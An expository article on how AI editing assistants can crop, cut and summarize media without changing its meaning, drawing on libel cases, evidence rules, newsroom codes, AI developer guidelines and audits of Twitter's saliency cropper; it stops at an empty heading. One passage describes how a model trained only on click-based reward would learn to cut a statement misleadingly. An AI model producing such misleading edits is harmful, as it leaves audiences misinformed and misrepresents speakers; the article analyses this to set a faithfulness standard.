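# How AI editing assistants can crop, cut and summarize media without changing its meaning

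## What it means for an edit to change the meaning

An editing assistant is an AI system that chooses and makes edits to pictures, recordings or documents on a person's instructions. The source is the full picture, recording or text, and the edit is the cropped, cut or summarized version that reaches an audience. Journalists and press officers have long made such edits by hand, drawing complaints about being quoted out of context, but with an assistant, software chooses what to remove.

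*Prompt-Driven Agentic Video Editing System* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that edits hours of uploaded footage from one typed request, such as for a three-minute explainer of a lecture. A language model works through the footage in segments, writes timestamped descriptions of the dialogue, events and mood, plans a storyboard, drafts a narration and picks clips to go with it. The user can inspect these plans, but nobody has to watch the footage. *Unified Agentic Video Editing Across Levels of Complexity and Creativity* (Nath, Ferres and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable system built at the media company Bertelsmann, which took 24 steps and 52 calls to other software to make a film-style trailer. With systems like these, the person who requests an edit may know the source no better than the audience does.

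### Space, time and words

Cropping keeps one part of a picture and discards the rest. Cutting removes one or more stretches of a recording. If the stretches on either side of a cut then play as one, the join is called a splice, and a listener may be unable to notice it. Summarizing replaces the source with fewer words. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (Gilhuly and Shahzad, 2025) separates extractive summaries, which copy passages from the source, from abstractive ones, which use new wording. An extractive summary is in effect a cut made in text. An abstractive summary can add claims that aren't in the source as well as omit ones that are, because the model writes the sentences itself.

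In an invented example, a town councillor says on camera, "I will vote to close the clinic if the county pays for a new one. If it does not, I will vote against." A photograph shows the councillor facing a crowd of protesters. An editor asks an assistant for one picture, one short clip and one sentence of text.

Cropping out the sky is harmless if the councillor and the crowd both stay in the photo, but showing the councillor alone is misleading beside an article on how residents received the plan. For the clip, the assistant could safely drop the greeting and keep both sentences of the answer. If it ends the clip at the word "clinic", the audience hears only "I will vote to close the clinic." A one-sentence summary could read "The councillor's vote on closing the clinic depends on the county", which is vague but harmless. A misleading summary would be "The councillor will vote against closing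 the clinic", which contradicts half of what the councillor said and gives the opposite impression from the shortened clip.

The amount an edit removes is a poor guide to how much it changes the meaning. The vague summary leaves out nearly everything of interest, including which way the councillor leans, but it doesn't give readers a false idea.

### Knowing less and believing something false

Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from mistakenly believing that it is Riga, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*. In *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship*, Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2000) drew the same distinction between uninformed citizens, who have no belief on a matter, and misinformed ones, who confidently hold a wrong belief.

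Kuklinski and colleagues had reasons for thinking it worse to be misinformed than uninformed. In a telephone survey of Illinois residents, they quizzed one group on six basic facts about welfare. Only 3% got more than half of them right, and on most items the errors leaned against welfare. Guesses by people who know nothing should roughly cancel out across a population, but a shared false belief shifts overall opinion. People who hold such a belief firmly should also resist correction. The study didn't test edited media, but the point about shared beliefs applies there too, because a misleading clip can give thousands of viewers the same wrong idea.

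An omission can leave people misinformed, not just uninformed, even if every statement is true. Kuklinski and colleagues explain that when information is missing, people "fill in the blanks" from what they already believe, and once they have stored the inference in memory, they cannot tell it from a fact they learned. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the interpretation that the evidence and context warrant, whether or not each statement in the message is literally true. For example, Bill Clinton's statement "There is no improper relationship" may have been accurate in the present tense, but it invited people to believe that there had never been one.

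An edit can mislead people without anyone intending it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers use "deceive" only for deliberate acts and "mislead" for causing false beliefs either on purpose or by accident. "Mislead" suits an editing assistant better, because the viewer's false belief is the same whatever happened inside the software. An edit is faithful to the degree that what it leads people to believe about its source is true. The source's own claims don't have to be true, so if the councillor was lying about the vote, a faithful clip reproduces the lie.

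### Asking the same questions of source and edit

A simple way to test whether an edit changes the meaning is to compare two people's answers to the same questions. One person answers from the source and the other from the edit alone, and both can answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell".

*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) defines the consistency of a machine-written summary as the similarity between the answers found in the summary and in the source when the questions are the same. Gilhuly and Shahzad limited the answers to "yes", "no" and "unknown" so that a program could compare them directly. If a "yes" or "no" from the source becomes "unknown" in the summary, they class the summary as non-informative on that point. If "yes" becomes "no", or the reverse, they record a factual inconsistency. If "unknown" becomes "yes" or "no", they call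 it a hallucination.

For an editor, "cannot tell" is ordinary loss and a contrary answer is a change of meaning. Settling a question that the source left open belongs with the contrary answers, since the audience again believes something the source does not support. Applied to the councillor, the test gives these results:

| Edit | Question | From the source | From the edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
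| Crop without the sky | Was it cloudy? | Yes | Cannot tell | Ordinary loss |
| Crop without the crowd, beside an article on residents' reactions | Did the councillor face protesters? | Yes | No | Change of meaning |
| Clip without the greeting | Did the councillor greet the reporter? | Yes | Cannot tell | Ordinary loss |
| "I will vote to close the clinic" | Would the councillor vote for closure if the county paid nothing? | No | Yes | Change of meaning |
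| "The councillor's vote … depends on the county" | Would county money for a new clinic win the councillor's vote? | Yes | Cannot tell | Ordinary loss |
| "The councillor will vote against closing the clinic" | Would county money for a new clinic win the councillor's vote? | Yes | No | Change of meaning |

Questions drawn from the edit tend to expose false beliefs, while questions drawn from the source expose gaps. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses both sets. It reports the share of the source's questions that the summary can answer and separately lists the points on which the two texts give different answers. Gilhuly and Shahzad's consistency score is the share of questions with matching answers, so a lost answer lowers it as much as a reversed one. That is too coarse for editing, because shortening a text often means losing some answers.

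How freely the second person may infer also matters. Nguyen and colleagues instruct their model to answer only from what the summary explicitly states. Under that rule, someone who sees the picture cropped to the councillor would have to answer "cannot tell" when asked about protesters. Most people would give the same answer if the picture were in a staff directory, but if it ran next to an article about the public's reaction, many would conclude that no one had objected. The second person should therefore answer as an ordinary member of the audience would on seeing the edit where it appears.

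The technical term for this relation between texts is entailment. One text entails another when the first, if true, makes the second true. In practice researchers use a looser standard, which *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) reproduces. Under this standard, the first text entails the second if a person reading the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true. If the reader would infer that the second is false, the texts contradict each other, and if the reader could infer neither, the relation is neutral. Entailment runs in one direction, so a faithful summary has to follow from its source, but not the other way around. For example, the councillor's full statement entails "The councillor set a condition", but nobody could recover the full statement from that sentence.

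Readers do not always draw the same conclusions from the same material, so "what the audience concludes" can be two or three different things. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which the same five people judged 225 statements twice, first against a caption and then against the photograph it described. All five agreed on 105 statements with the caption and on 92 with the photograph. Even when they disagreed, they were fairly sure of their answers. The researchers had picked statements whose truth the caption left open, so disagreement may be rarer in everyday material.

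### Routes to a contrary answer

Fact-checkers have classified misleading edits for some years. The categories in a 2019 Washington Post guide, as listed by VideoNuze, include isolation (a brief clip that creates a false narrative), omission (a video with large portions missing, presented as complete) and splicing. According to Reporters' Lab's *MediaReview*, the guide grew into MediaReview, a shared vocabulary for labelling manipulated media, after two years of work with fact-checkers and technology companies. Yi classifies public messages more broadly, and found that most misleading ones involved no fabrication. They exaggerated, left things out, put material in the wrong context, misattributed it or invited a conclusion that the evidence did not support.

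Most changes of meaning caused by crops, cuts and summaries happen in one of seven ways. Several of these are forms of context loss, the removal of material that affects how people understand what remains.

- A *dropped condition* turns an "if" into a promise, as in the clip that stops at "clinic". A checklist for judging summaries in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a question on exactly this: whether conditional or uncertain information comes out as definite.
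- A *missing person or object* changes what a picture appears to record. The MediaReview definition *EditedOrCroppedContent* covers part of an image presented "to mislead the viewer", a phrase that suggests a purpose. An assistant can produce the same picture with none.
- A *false join* makes a new sentence out of old ones. Remove the councillor's first seven words and later "If it does not", and what remains is "if the county pays for a new one, I will vote against". Every word is the councillor's own, in the original order, and the position is reversed. A splice in a speech by Donald Trump brought the BBC programme *Panorama* into a dispute of this kind.
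- A *lost tone of voice* can make a joke or a denial read as a plain statement. Someone accused of theft who answers "Yeah, right, of course I did" with heavy irony has denied it, but the transcript reads like a confession. The agents that Nath and colleagues built choose shots from transcripts and written descriptions instead of the video itself, so they can respect only the tone that those texts record. Ding and colleagues have their model note tone and body language for this sort of use.
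- A *wrong attribution* gives one person's words or actions to another, for example if the summary credits the councillor's promise to a county official. Ding and colleagues report that language models often struggle to work out who is speaking when they see a scene without the wider story.
- An *overgeneralization* stretches a claim beyond its subject. "The council plans to close its clinics" takes one member for the whole body and one building for all of them.
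- A *framing shift* changes tone or emphasis and so alters the impression, though each statement may be accurate. "Councillor ready to close clinic if county pays" and "Councillor will defend clinic unless county pays" report the same position. Questions about the facts get the same answers from both headlines, so a tester has to ask about the impression as well: does the councillor want the clinic gone? From the source, nobody can tell.

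### Saliency and reward

An assistant can choose what to keep in a picture using saliency, a model's prediction of where people will look. Twitter once cropped photographs automatically this way. In the councillor's photograph, the model might well pick out the face of the one person standing apart, and a tight crop around that face would lose the crowd. A person at the edge of a picture can determine what it means while attracting little attention, and saliency predicts only attention.

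Reward is the score that a training method teaches a model to increase. A separate reward model often supplies it, by giving each output a number or picking the better of two, as *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes. The trained model becomes good at whatever the score measures, which may have little to do with faithfulness. Nath and colleagues asked an AI judge which of two edits it would rather click on, and it chose trailers over plot summaries every time. Yet a model answered more questions about the plot correctly when given the summary than when given the trailer. That is fine for a television drama, since a trailer is supposed to withhold some of the plot. But an assistant trained only on clicks to cut news interviews would be rewarded for ending the councillor's statement at "clinic".

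## Choosing a standard of faithfulness

An assistant needs a rule for accepting or rejecting edits. Some rules protect the words themselves, while others protect the speaker, the audience or the customer who ordered the edit. Five standards cover most of the options, and the councillor's remarks about the clinic show where each one goes wrong.

### Five candidates

The easiest standard to check is *genuine material*, which requires every remaining word or pixel to come unaltered from the source. A program can verify this by matching the edit against the original. The standard detects fabrication, but crops and cuts can mislead without fabricating anything. "I will vote to close the clinic" passes because the councillor said exactly that. The splice "if the county pays for a new one, I will vote against" also passes. The harmless summary that the vote depends on the county fails because the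 councillor never used the word "depends".

Under the *speaker's meaning* standard, an edit must preserve what the speaker intended to convey. Both misleading clips fail this standard, and the summary passes. The standard is less helpful for the photograph, where nobody is stating anything and the councillor might well prefer the version without the protesters. Speakers can also be unreliable about what they meant once a remark has become embarrassing, so an assistant would have to infer the intention from the recording anyway.

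A third standard, based on the *audience's conclusions*, is that an edit must not lead an ordinary audience to any important conclusion that the source contradicts. This works for pictures as well as words, but someone has to predict what an audience will conclude and decide which conclusions are important. As worded, the standard also allows an edit that settles a question the source left open, such as the summary "The councillor expects the county to pay for a new clinic."

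*Fair completeness* requires an edit to include whatever an audience ought in fairness to hear along with the excerpt. The clip would clearly have to include the condition about county money. It is less clear whether it would also need the second sentence, "If it does not, I will vote against", since most listeners would guess that from the first. The limits of the requirement are also unclear. A fair-minded editor might think the county's budget or the councillor's past votes relevant, but a short clip has no room for them.

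Finally, an assistant could follow the *user's instruction*. The editor asked for one short clip, so the misleading clip that ends at "clinic" would comply. If the editor had asked for a clip of the councillor promising to close the clinic, only the misleading cut would comply. But unlike the other standards, this one rules out edits the user didn't request. An assistant asked to brighten the photograph shouldn't crop it as well, even if the crop would mislead nobody.

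| Edit | Genuine material | Speaker's meaning | Audience's conclusions | Fair completeness | User's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I will vote to close the clinic" | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| "if the county pays for a new one, I will vote against" | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Crop without the crowd, beside an article on residents' reactions | Pass | No answer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
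| "The councillor's vote … depends on the county" | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

### How far a quotation may change

American libel law faces a similar problem, because a person who sues over a misquotation must show that it was false, and the court must decide what to compare it with. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). The journalist Janet Malcolm had interviewed the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson for a two-part article. Masson sued over six passages that Malcolm had put in quotation marks but that matched nothing in more than 40 hours of taped interviews. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the writer knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

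Masson argued for something close to the genuine-material standard. Apart from corrections of grammar and syntax, he said, a writer who knowingly prints words the speaker did not use has knowingly printed a falsehood. The Supreme Court refused to go that far, partly because reporters who work from notes have to reconstruct what people said. Even with a tape, punctuation can distort a remark whose meaning depended on vocal emphasis, and a speaker may ramble or say one name while meaning another. The justices saw no way to separate tidying from other changes except by the meaning a reasonable reader would take from the statement. They held that a deliberate alteration amounts to knowing falsity only if it produces "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". They also observed that an exact quotation can distort meaning out of context.

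The justices also rejected the appeals court's looser test, which protected any altered quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker said. Readers take quotation marks to mean that they are getting the speaker's own statement and can judge it for themselves, so the Court would not give quotations the latitude it gives a writer who openly interprets an ambiguous source.

Under this test, five of the six passages could go to a jury. In the sixth, Malcolm quoted Masson as saying he chose his middle name because "it sounded better", but on the tape he said he "just liked it". The Court thought the difference immaterial.

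The most useful of the six passages for anyone who cuts recordings is one that Malcolm shortened. On the tape, Masson recounts how Kurt Eissler, the head of the Archives, urged him to keep quiet about his dismissal. Eissler said silence was the honourable thing, Masson would save face, and the Archives might take him back in a few years. "Well, he had the wrong man," Masson concludes. The published version kept the appeal to honour and dropped the two appeals to self-interest. Masson did say the closing line, but after the cut he seemed to be calling himself the wrong man for honourable conduct, a difference the Court found material.

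Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Antonin Scalia, dissented in part. White thought that a reporter who puts words in quotation marks, knowing that the speaker never said them, has knowingly told a falsehood, however small the change. Under the majority's rule, White wrote, "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much". A writer who can't remember the exact words can check the tape, if there is one, or leave out the quotation marks. White's view did not prevail in libel law, but it is a good rule for software. An editing assistant normally has the recording or document and can copy the words exactly. If they need tidying, it can paraphrase them without quotation marks.

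The ruling is a limited guide to faithfulness. It decided only that Masson's case could go to trial. Two trials followed, and according to *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, the second jury found some of the statements false and one of them defamatory, but not written with the recklessness that libel requires. Malcolm therefore won despite the false quotations. Libel also requires an injury to reputation, so a speaker would have no claim over an edit that turned a rude remark into a gracious one, although it would mislead the audience just as badly.

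Libel law protects paraphrase even more. In *Masson* the Supreme Court cited its earlier decision in *Time, Inc. v. Pape*, which concerned a magazine article on a US Commission on Civil Rights report. The article repeated the report's account of police brutality but left out that these were allegations from a civil complaint. In *Pape* the Court threw out the libel judgment, partly because the commission's own attitude to the allegations was unclear. An editor who applied the audience standard would still have put the word "alleged" back.

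### Genuine footage, false impression

Schroeder (2010), in *Price v. Stossel*, applied *Masson*, a case about printed words, to a clip in which every word was real. The television minister Frederick Price had said in a sermon, "I live in a 25-room mansion. I have my own $6 million yacht", and then listed a private jet, a helicopter and seven luxury cars. In March 2007 the ABC programme *20/20* used the clip in a report on wealthy preachers, introducing it by saying that Price "boasts". In the full sermon, Price was speaking as an imaginary rich man whose life was spiritually empty.

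ABC argued that the clip was substantially true because Price really was rich. He had a house worth $4.6 million, travelled in a Gulfstream jet that his church owned and wore an $8,500 watch. The trial judge compared the possessions described in the clip with those Price actually had, found the match close enough and dismissed the case. The appeals court reversed that part of the decision. Schroeder wrote that when a broadcaster presents material as a quotation, courts should compare the meaning of the clip as broadcast with the meaning of the speaker's words in their original context. Price had made no claim about his own wealth in the sermon, so the clip materially changed the meaning of his words.

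An assistant likewise needs to compare a clip with its source. If it checks the clip against an encyclopedia or a news search instead, it may find the clip factually accurate and approve it, even though the speaker never said that about himself. It also needs to check more than the few seconds on either side of a cut, since the sentence that sets up a parable may come several minutes earlier.

The court decided little beyond this. ABC had sought dismissal under a California law that lets judges throw out weak suits against public speech early, and had argued only that the clip was not false. Schroeder expressed no opinion on whether Price could prove intent or damages. The court also upheld the dismissal of Price's claims that the report implied crime or dishonesty. In its on-air correction, seven weeks after the broadcast, ABC said it had thought Price was talking about himself. Price alleged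 that an outside group had supplied the footage. An assistant that receives an excerpt someone else has already cut is poorly placed to judge it, because the file may not contain the missing context.

*Virginia Citizens Defense League v. Couric* concerned a different kind of genuine footage. The journalist Katie Couric interviewed members of a gun-rights group for the 2016 documentary *Under the Gun*. In the film, she asks how, without background checks, one would stop felons or terrorists from buying guns, and the panel members look away or shift in their seats for about nine seconds of silence. According to the appeals court, whose account is reproduced at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fourth Circuit Rejects Libel Claims over Misleading Edits*, the question drew about six minutes of answers and three more of discussion. The filmmakers took the silence from footage shot before the interview,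 when Couric had asked everyone to sit quietly while technicians calibrated the equipment. Texas Public Radio (2016) reported that, in the unedited audio, one man immediately replied that people who are not in jail should still have their basic rights.

That silence was real footage and contained no words, so the edit altered none of the panel's words and a check on transcripts would have found nothing wrong. Someone who asked "Did the panel have an answer?" would have caught the problem at once, because the answer was yes in the source and no in the film. The misleading part lasted twelve seconds in a mostly accurate segment of just over three minutes. Couric later admitted that it was misleading. The director, Stephanie Soechtig, said the pause was meant to let viewers consider the question.

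The group and two of its members still lost. The court called the editing choices "questionable" but held that the film could not reasonably carry a defamatory meaning under Virginia law, because at worst it showed a few people without a ready answer to a hard policy question. The judges therefore never decided whether the edit was false. The trial judge had found that the edit wasn't false, a conclusion that The Volokh Conspiracy criticized while agreeing that the suit should fail. A filmmaker's win in a libel suit is thus weak evidence that an edit was faithful. Someone writing a standard for an assistant can borrow libel judges' comparison of the published version with the original, and leave out the requirements about reputation and intent, which exist to protect speech from lawsuits.

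### When the rest must come too

The fair-completeness standard has a legal counterpart in Rule 106 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence. If one side introduces part of a statement, the other side can require any other part, or any other statement, that "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time". An amendment that took effect in December 2023 extended the rule from writings and recordings to all statements, including unrecorded speech and sign language. It also stopped the first side from blocking the missing part as hearsay. The hearsay rule normally prevents either side from using out-of-court statements to prove what they assert.

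Capra, Saltzburg and Arguello (2023), in *Evidence*, reprint the drafting committee's example. A murder defendant says that he once owned the murder weapon but sold it months before the killing. If the prosecution introduces only the first part, jurors will wrongly think he admitted to owning the weapon at the time of the crime. The defence can then introduce the rest of the statement.

The committee also set a limit that answers much of the worry about where completeness stops. The rule admits a missing passage only if the excerpt has created a false impression about the statement itself and the passage would correct it, not merely because the passage might interest the jury. For example, a defendant who first denies guilt and later confesses cannot insist on including the denial merely because it contradicts the confession. On this reading, the clip has to include the councillor's condition,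 because people misunderstand the remark without it. It can leave out the county's budget, since that omission gives nobody a wrong idea of what the councillor said.

Rule 106 depends on an opponent in court who knows the whole statement and has good reason to object. By default, the missing part is introduced together with the excerpt, though judges have some discretion over timing. Published media usually have no such opponent to represent viewers, and a remedy can take weeks, as ABC's correction to Price showed. An editing assistant would have to raise the opponent's objection itself before the edit is published.

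### Rules in newsrooms

News organizations set stricter standards for their staff than libel law does. The Associated Press has long told its journalists not to alter quotations, even to correct grammar, and to paraphrase if a remark is too muddled to print. That is close to Justice White's position. With photographs, the agency allows cropping and modest adjustments of tone but forbids adding or removing anything within the frame. The US National Press Photographers Association puts more weight on how others will interpret the result. Under its code, members should preserve the context of a picture as well as its content, and should not alter images or sound in ways that could mislead viewers or misrepresent the people shown. The BBC, which Donald Trump sued over the *Panorama* splice, has guidelines that require it not to knowingly and materially mislead audiences, and to treat contributors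 fairly.

A rule that only permits cropping does not distinguish between removing the sky and removing the crowd from the councillor's photograph. A duty to preserve context does, although the photographer must still work out which context matters. Under the BBC's approach, the councillor can have grounds for complaint even when the audience does not. For example, a clip might tell viewers nothing false about the councillor's position but show only the moment they lost their temper in an otherwise calm half-hour interview. These codes are also written for trained people who were often at the event or have watched the tape, and who can ask a colleague when they're unsure. They can work with an instruction like "preserve the context", but software needs a definition of what counts as failure.

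### Rules written for AI models

The large AI developers publish guidance on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) advises that a model can reduce the impact of its mistakes by controlling side effects, staying within bounds and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. The model should follow the instructions of users and developers unless they fall into specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. If an editing tool dropped the councillor's condition when asked to "tighten this up", that would be such a side effect.

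The February 2025 version of the Spec ranks instructions by authority, in the order platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the blogger thezvi. Two rules at the user level apply to editing. The first is that the model should avoid overstepping, so when it transforms a text it should change only what the user asked it to change. The second forbids lying, including by withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. Another rule bars the model from steering users toward its own agenda, including through selective emphasis. All of these rules protect the user but barely address the people who later watch the user's clip.

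Anthropic calls the equivalent document for its Claude models a constitution. The January 2026 version rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing, and the clip ending at "clinic" fits that description. But the honesty rules apply to what Claude sincerely asserts. Persuasive writing that a user requests does not count as lying, and Claude is supposed to judge any harm from it under other parts of the document.

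It is unclear whether an assistant's honesty rules cover an edit that the user will publish. One can argue that they do not, because the user publishes the clip under their own name and the assistant asserts nothing to the public, much as a film-processing lab asserts nothing about the photographs it prints. That argument is reasonable when the user has seen the source and knows what is missing.

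When a user asks an assistant to "find the councillor's answer about the clinic," the assistant presents the clip it returns as the councillor's answer. If the clip leaves out a condition the councillor attached, the assistant has misled its own user, which ordinary honesty already forbids. Many cases will be of this kind. But some users will know a clip is misleading and want it anyway. The assistant isn't deceiving them, so the objection has to rest on harm to the audience and the speaker, a judgment that satire and open advocacy complicate further. Honesty rules will therefore cover careless edits, but developers need additional rules for deliberately misleading ones.

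Written rules also describe how a developer wants models to behave, and models fall short of them. When OpenAI tested its models against the Model Spec, overall compliance for the later GPT-5 models was in the mid-to-high 80s.

### If every edit selects

Many editors would object to any standard of faithfulness, because all editing is selection and there is no neutral way to reduce an hour to a minute. An editor who keeps the councillor's answer and cuts the greeting has already decided what the story is. The Supreme Court conceded part of this in *Masson* when it observed that journalists rarely report a public figure's full and exact statement, even when they have a tape. If no edit is neutral, then either every edit fails a standard that demands neutrality, or the standard is one editor's taste presented as fairness.

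The objection works against requiring neutrality, but a standard of faithfulness doesn't have to require it. The standard can restrict what an audience ends up believing about the source and leave the emphasis to the editor. A local paper may lead with the clinic, a business paper with the county's money, and a third may ignore the councillor altogether. Their readers will learn different things, but none of the papers has to leave readers believing that the councillor made an unconditional promise.

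An editor can choose what to emphasize, as long as the emphasis doesn't lead most readers to a false conclusion. The headline "Councillor ready to close clinic if county pays" is acceptable if readers merely notice the closure before the condition, but not if most of them conclude that the councillor wants the clinic gone. An editor can test this by asking a few people who have read only the headline what they think the councillor wants, but asking them whether the headline is neutral wouldn't help.

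A harder version of the objection is that conclusions are no more objective than emphasis. This has some merit, since the five people in Riedler and colleagues' study often disagreed about the same photograph. Judges did little better in the cases above. The trial court in *Masson* would not have let any of the six quotations go to a jury, the Supreme Court would have sent five, and White saw knowing falsehood in all six. But the disagreement was over particular passages. The Couric silence and the clip ending at "clinic" clearly change the meaning, and a standard can firmly reject edits like those while admitting that other cases are doubtful.

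### A working standard

The audience standard makes the best foundation, because it is the only one of the five that gave the right verdict on the clips, the crop and the summary without an open-ended duty to add material. It needs one repair, to cover conclusions that the source leaves open as well as those it contradicts. The other standards then supply narrower rules. In full:

> An edit is acceptable if an ordinary member of its audience, encountering it where it will appear, would draw no important conclusion about the source that the full source does not support. A conclusion is important if it concerns a fact, person or position the audience is likely to care about. Anything presented as a quotation or as continuous speech must use the speaker's own words in their original sense. If an edit fails, the assistant restores only as much of the source as it needs to remove the false conclusion.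 It makes no other changes the user did not request, and an unfaithful edit is still unfaithful if the user asked for it.

A change that violates the first sentence is a material change in meaning. The councillor's clip needs eight more words, "if the county pays for a new one", and the photograph needs enough of the crowd to show that it was there. The vague summary can stay as it is, although an editor may reasonably find it dull. The last clause determines only how to describe the edit, not whether the assistant should still make it for a user who insists.

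Several kinds of case remain unclear, including clips that only some viewers understand correctly. Most editors would accept a clip that nine in ten viewers understand, but the standard sets no threshold. The right one presumably depends on what the remaining viewers might do as a result of their mistake. For example, a mistaken idea about a drug dose matters more than one about a council vote.

Ambiguous sources are also hard to summarize faithfully. If the councillor had mumbled something that could be heard as either "the county pays" or "the country pays", a summary ought to leave both readings open. A five-word headline may not have room for that, and the editor will have to pick a reading or write the headline about something else.

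Tidying raises a similar difficulty. When an assistant removes the ums and long pauses from an interview, the facts stay the same, but the speaker seems quicker and more certain than they really were. This hardly matters in a cookery programme, but when the speaker is a candidate for office or a witness, hesitation may be what people most want to judge. This is the reverse of the Couric edit, and speakers are unlikely to complain because it usually flatters them.

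Whether an edit meets the standard also depends on where it will appear, which the assistant may not know. If someone later copies the councillor's staff-directory picture into the article about residents' reactions, the crop was still acceptable when the assistant made it, and the person who moved it created the false impression.

Finally, a clip can be faithful to its source but out of date. If the councillor withdrew the offer the next morning, a clip of the full two-sentence answer would still represent the interview accurately, but it would mislead viewers about how the councillor plans to vote. The clip would meet the standard, which only requires an edit to be faithful to its source. An editor who knows about the withdrawal should mention it in the caption.

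## Cropping pictures

A website may have to fit one photograph into a square thumbnail, a tall phone screen and a wide banner, so software now makes many crops that no editor looks at. The best-documented example is Twitter's automatic cropper. Twitter introduced it in 2018 and stopped using it for most photographs in 2021, after users complained that it favoured white faces and cut off women's heads.

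### Twitter's automatic cropper

Twitter cropped photographs to keep their size consistent and fit more posts on each screen, according to its *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). It chose each crop using a model trained on recordings of human eye movements to predict saliency, or how likely people are to look at each part of a picture.

*Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), by three Twitter employees, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, describes how Twitter's automatic cropper worked. The software laid a grid of points over the picture, and the model gave each point a saliency score. The cropper then trimmed either the width or the height to reach the required shape, keeping the highest-scoring point inside the frame and as near the centre as the picture's edges allowed. It repeated this for each shape that devices needed. If the scores on the left and right sides nearly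 mirrored each other, it kept the middle of the picture. Otherwise it based the crop on the highest-scoring point, even if another point scored almost as high.

In September 2020, Twitter users began posting long, thin pictures with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other to see which one the preview would show. The most famous paired Senator Mitch McConnell with Barack Obama, and the preview showed McConnell, as Wyrich reported in the Daily Dot. According to Masters of Media's *Who gets previewed?* (2020), Twitter executive Dantley Davis looked into whether facial hair explained one such result and wrote, "I am as frustrated as everyone else."

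Twitter replied on 1 October in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). Before launch, its staff had combined faces from two demographic groups in one picture, 200 times for each pair of groups, and recorded where the top point fell. They had found no racial or gender bias, but they had not published the test. It was also too small to rule out bias. With 200 trials, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, which is larger than the 4-point overall racial gap that Twitter later reported.

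Twitter promised that photographs would appear in a post as the user saw them while writing it. In March 2021 it began testing a display that showed photographs of standard proportions without cropping them, and by May everyone had it. The company concluded that cropping "is a decision best made by people".

### Who the cropper kept

For their audit, Yee and colleagues built the WikiCeleb collection from photographs of celebrities on Wikidata, a public database that also supplied each person's gender and ethnic group. They compared Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each of the six pairings of these groups, they drew one picture at random from each group, joined the two side by side and noted which person the top point fell on. They did this 10,000 times per pairing, which reduced the margin of error to 1 percentage point.

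Their measure of fairness was demographic parity, which here means that the cropper should pick the two groups about equally often. The model fails for group *a*, compared with group *b*, if

> P(R = 1 | A = a) / P(R = 1 | A = b) ≤ 1 − ε

A is the person's group, R = 1 means that the top point is on that person, and ε is the inequality the tester will tolerate. When a white woman was paired with a Black man, the top point was on the woman in 63.5% of pairings and on the man in 36.5%, the widest gap in the audit. The ratio is 36.5 / 63.5, or about 0.57. A tester who set ε at 0.2 would require a ratio above 0.8, so the model would fail. Overall, Twitter reported differences from an even split of 8 percentage points in favour of women and 4 in favour of white people.

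The racial result depended on how the pictures were combined. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately and then compared the two top scores, the preference for white men over Black men reversed and the preference for white women over Black women shrank, but the preference for women remained. One possible reason for the racial disparity is that light skin stands out against the dark backgrounds of most WikiCeleb photographs. The cropping tool had favoured Black faces in a user's informal test with a plain white background. The researchers called the contrast explanation speculative and added that it would not excuse the disparity.

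An outside audit found the results even less stable. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, copied the proportions of the Obama and McConnell picture and filled it with standardized portraits from a research collection. They gave 500 pictures per pairing to Twitter's cropper, to Google's, and to Apple's saliency model combined with Twitter's cropping rule. Three of the six pairings came out as follows, with the white person's count first:

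| Faces in the picture | Twitter | Google | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| White woman, Black man | 448 to 52 | 99 to 299 | 111 to 389 |
| White woman, Black woman | 409 to 91 | 180 to 209 | 104 to 396 |
| White man, Black man | 294 to 206 | 128 to 265 | 137 to 363 |

Google's counts fall short of 500 because many of its crops showed only the white space between the faces. On the original viral picture, Google's cropper would have kept Obama, while Apple's model put the most salient point on McConnell's red tie.

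Prabhu and colleagues warned that changing the lighting, the background or the picture's proportions could greatly change these counts, so a company could easily find a test that made its cropper look fair. They also pointed out that Twitter had audited its own product and that nobody had peer-reviewed the audit. Their criticism applies to any single fairness figure for a cropper, including the 63.5%.

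The two audits also seem to disagree about how often cropping favours women's bodies over their faces. Yee and colleagues took 100 tall photographs of each gender, all with more than one salient region, and found that at most 3 in each 100 had a crop that missed the head, because the model had picked out something like the number on a sports shirt. Prabhu and colleagues suspected that lettering caused such crops, and collected 336 full-length photographs of women at red-carpet events, in front of walls of sponsors' logos. Twitter's cropper centred on the body instead of the face in 138 of them, or 41%. Google's cropper cut into the face in three, and Apple's model produced no such crops.

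These findings are compatible, because both teams traced the failures to logos, numbers and accessories, and the second team chose pictures full of them. A 3% failure rate on a mixed collection is therefore a poor guide to how often crops will fail at an awards ceremony. Yee and colleagues acknowledged that viewers see only a woman whose head has been cropped out and cannot know that a logo caused it. Verő's *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive* reports a small follow-up in which the same model tended to pick cluttered rooms from poorer homes and shiny or branded objects from richer ones.

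### How a slight lead becomes an exclusion

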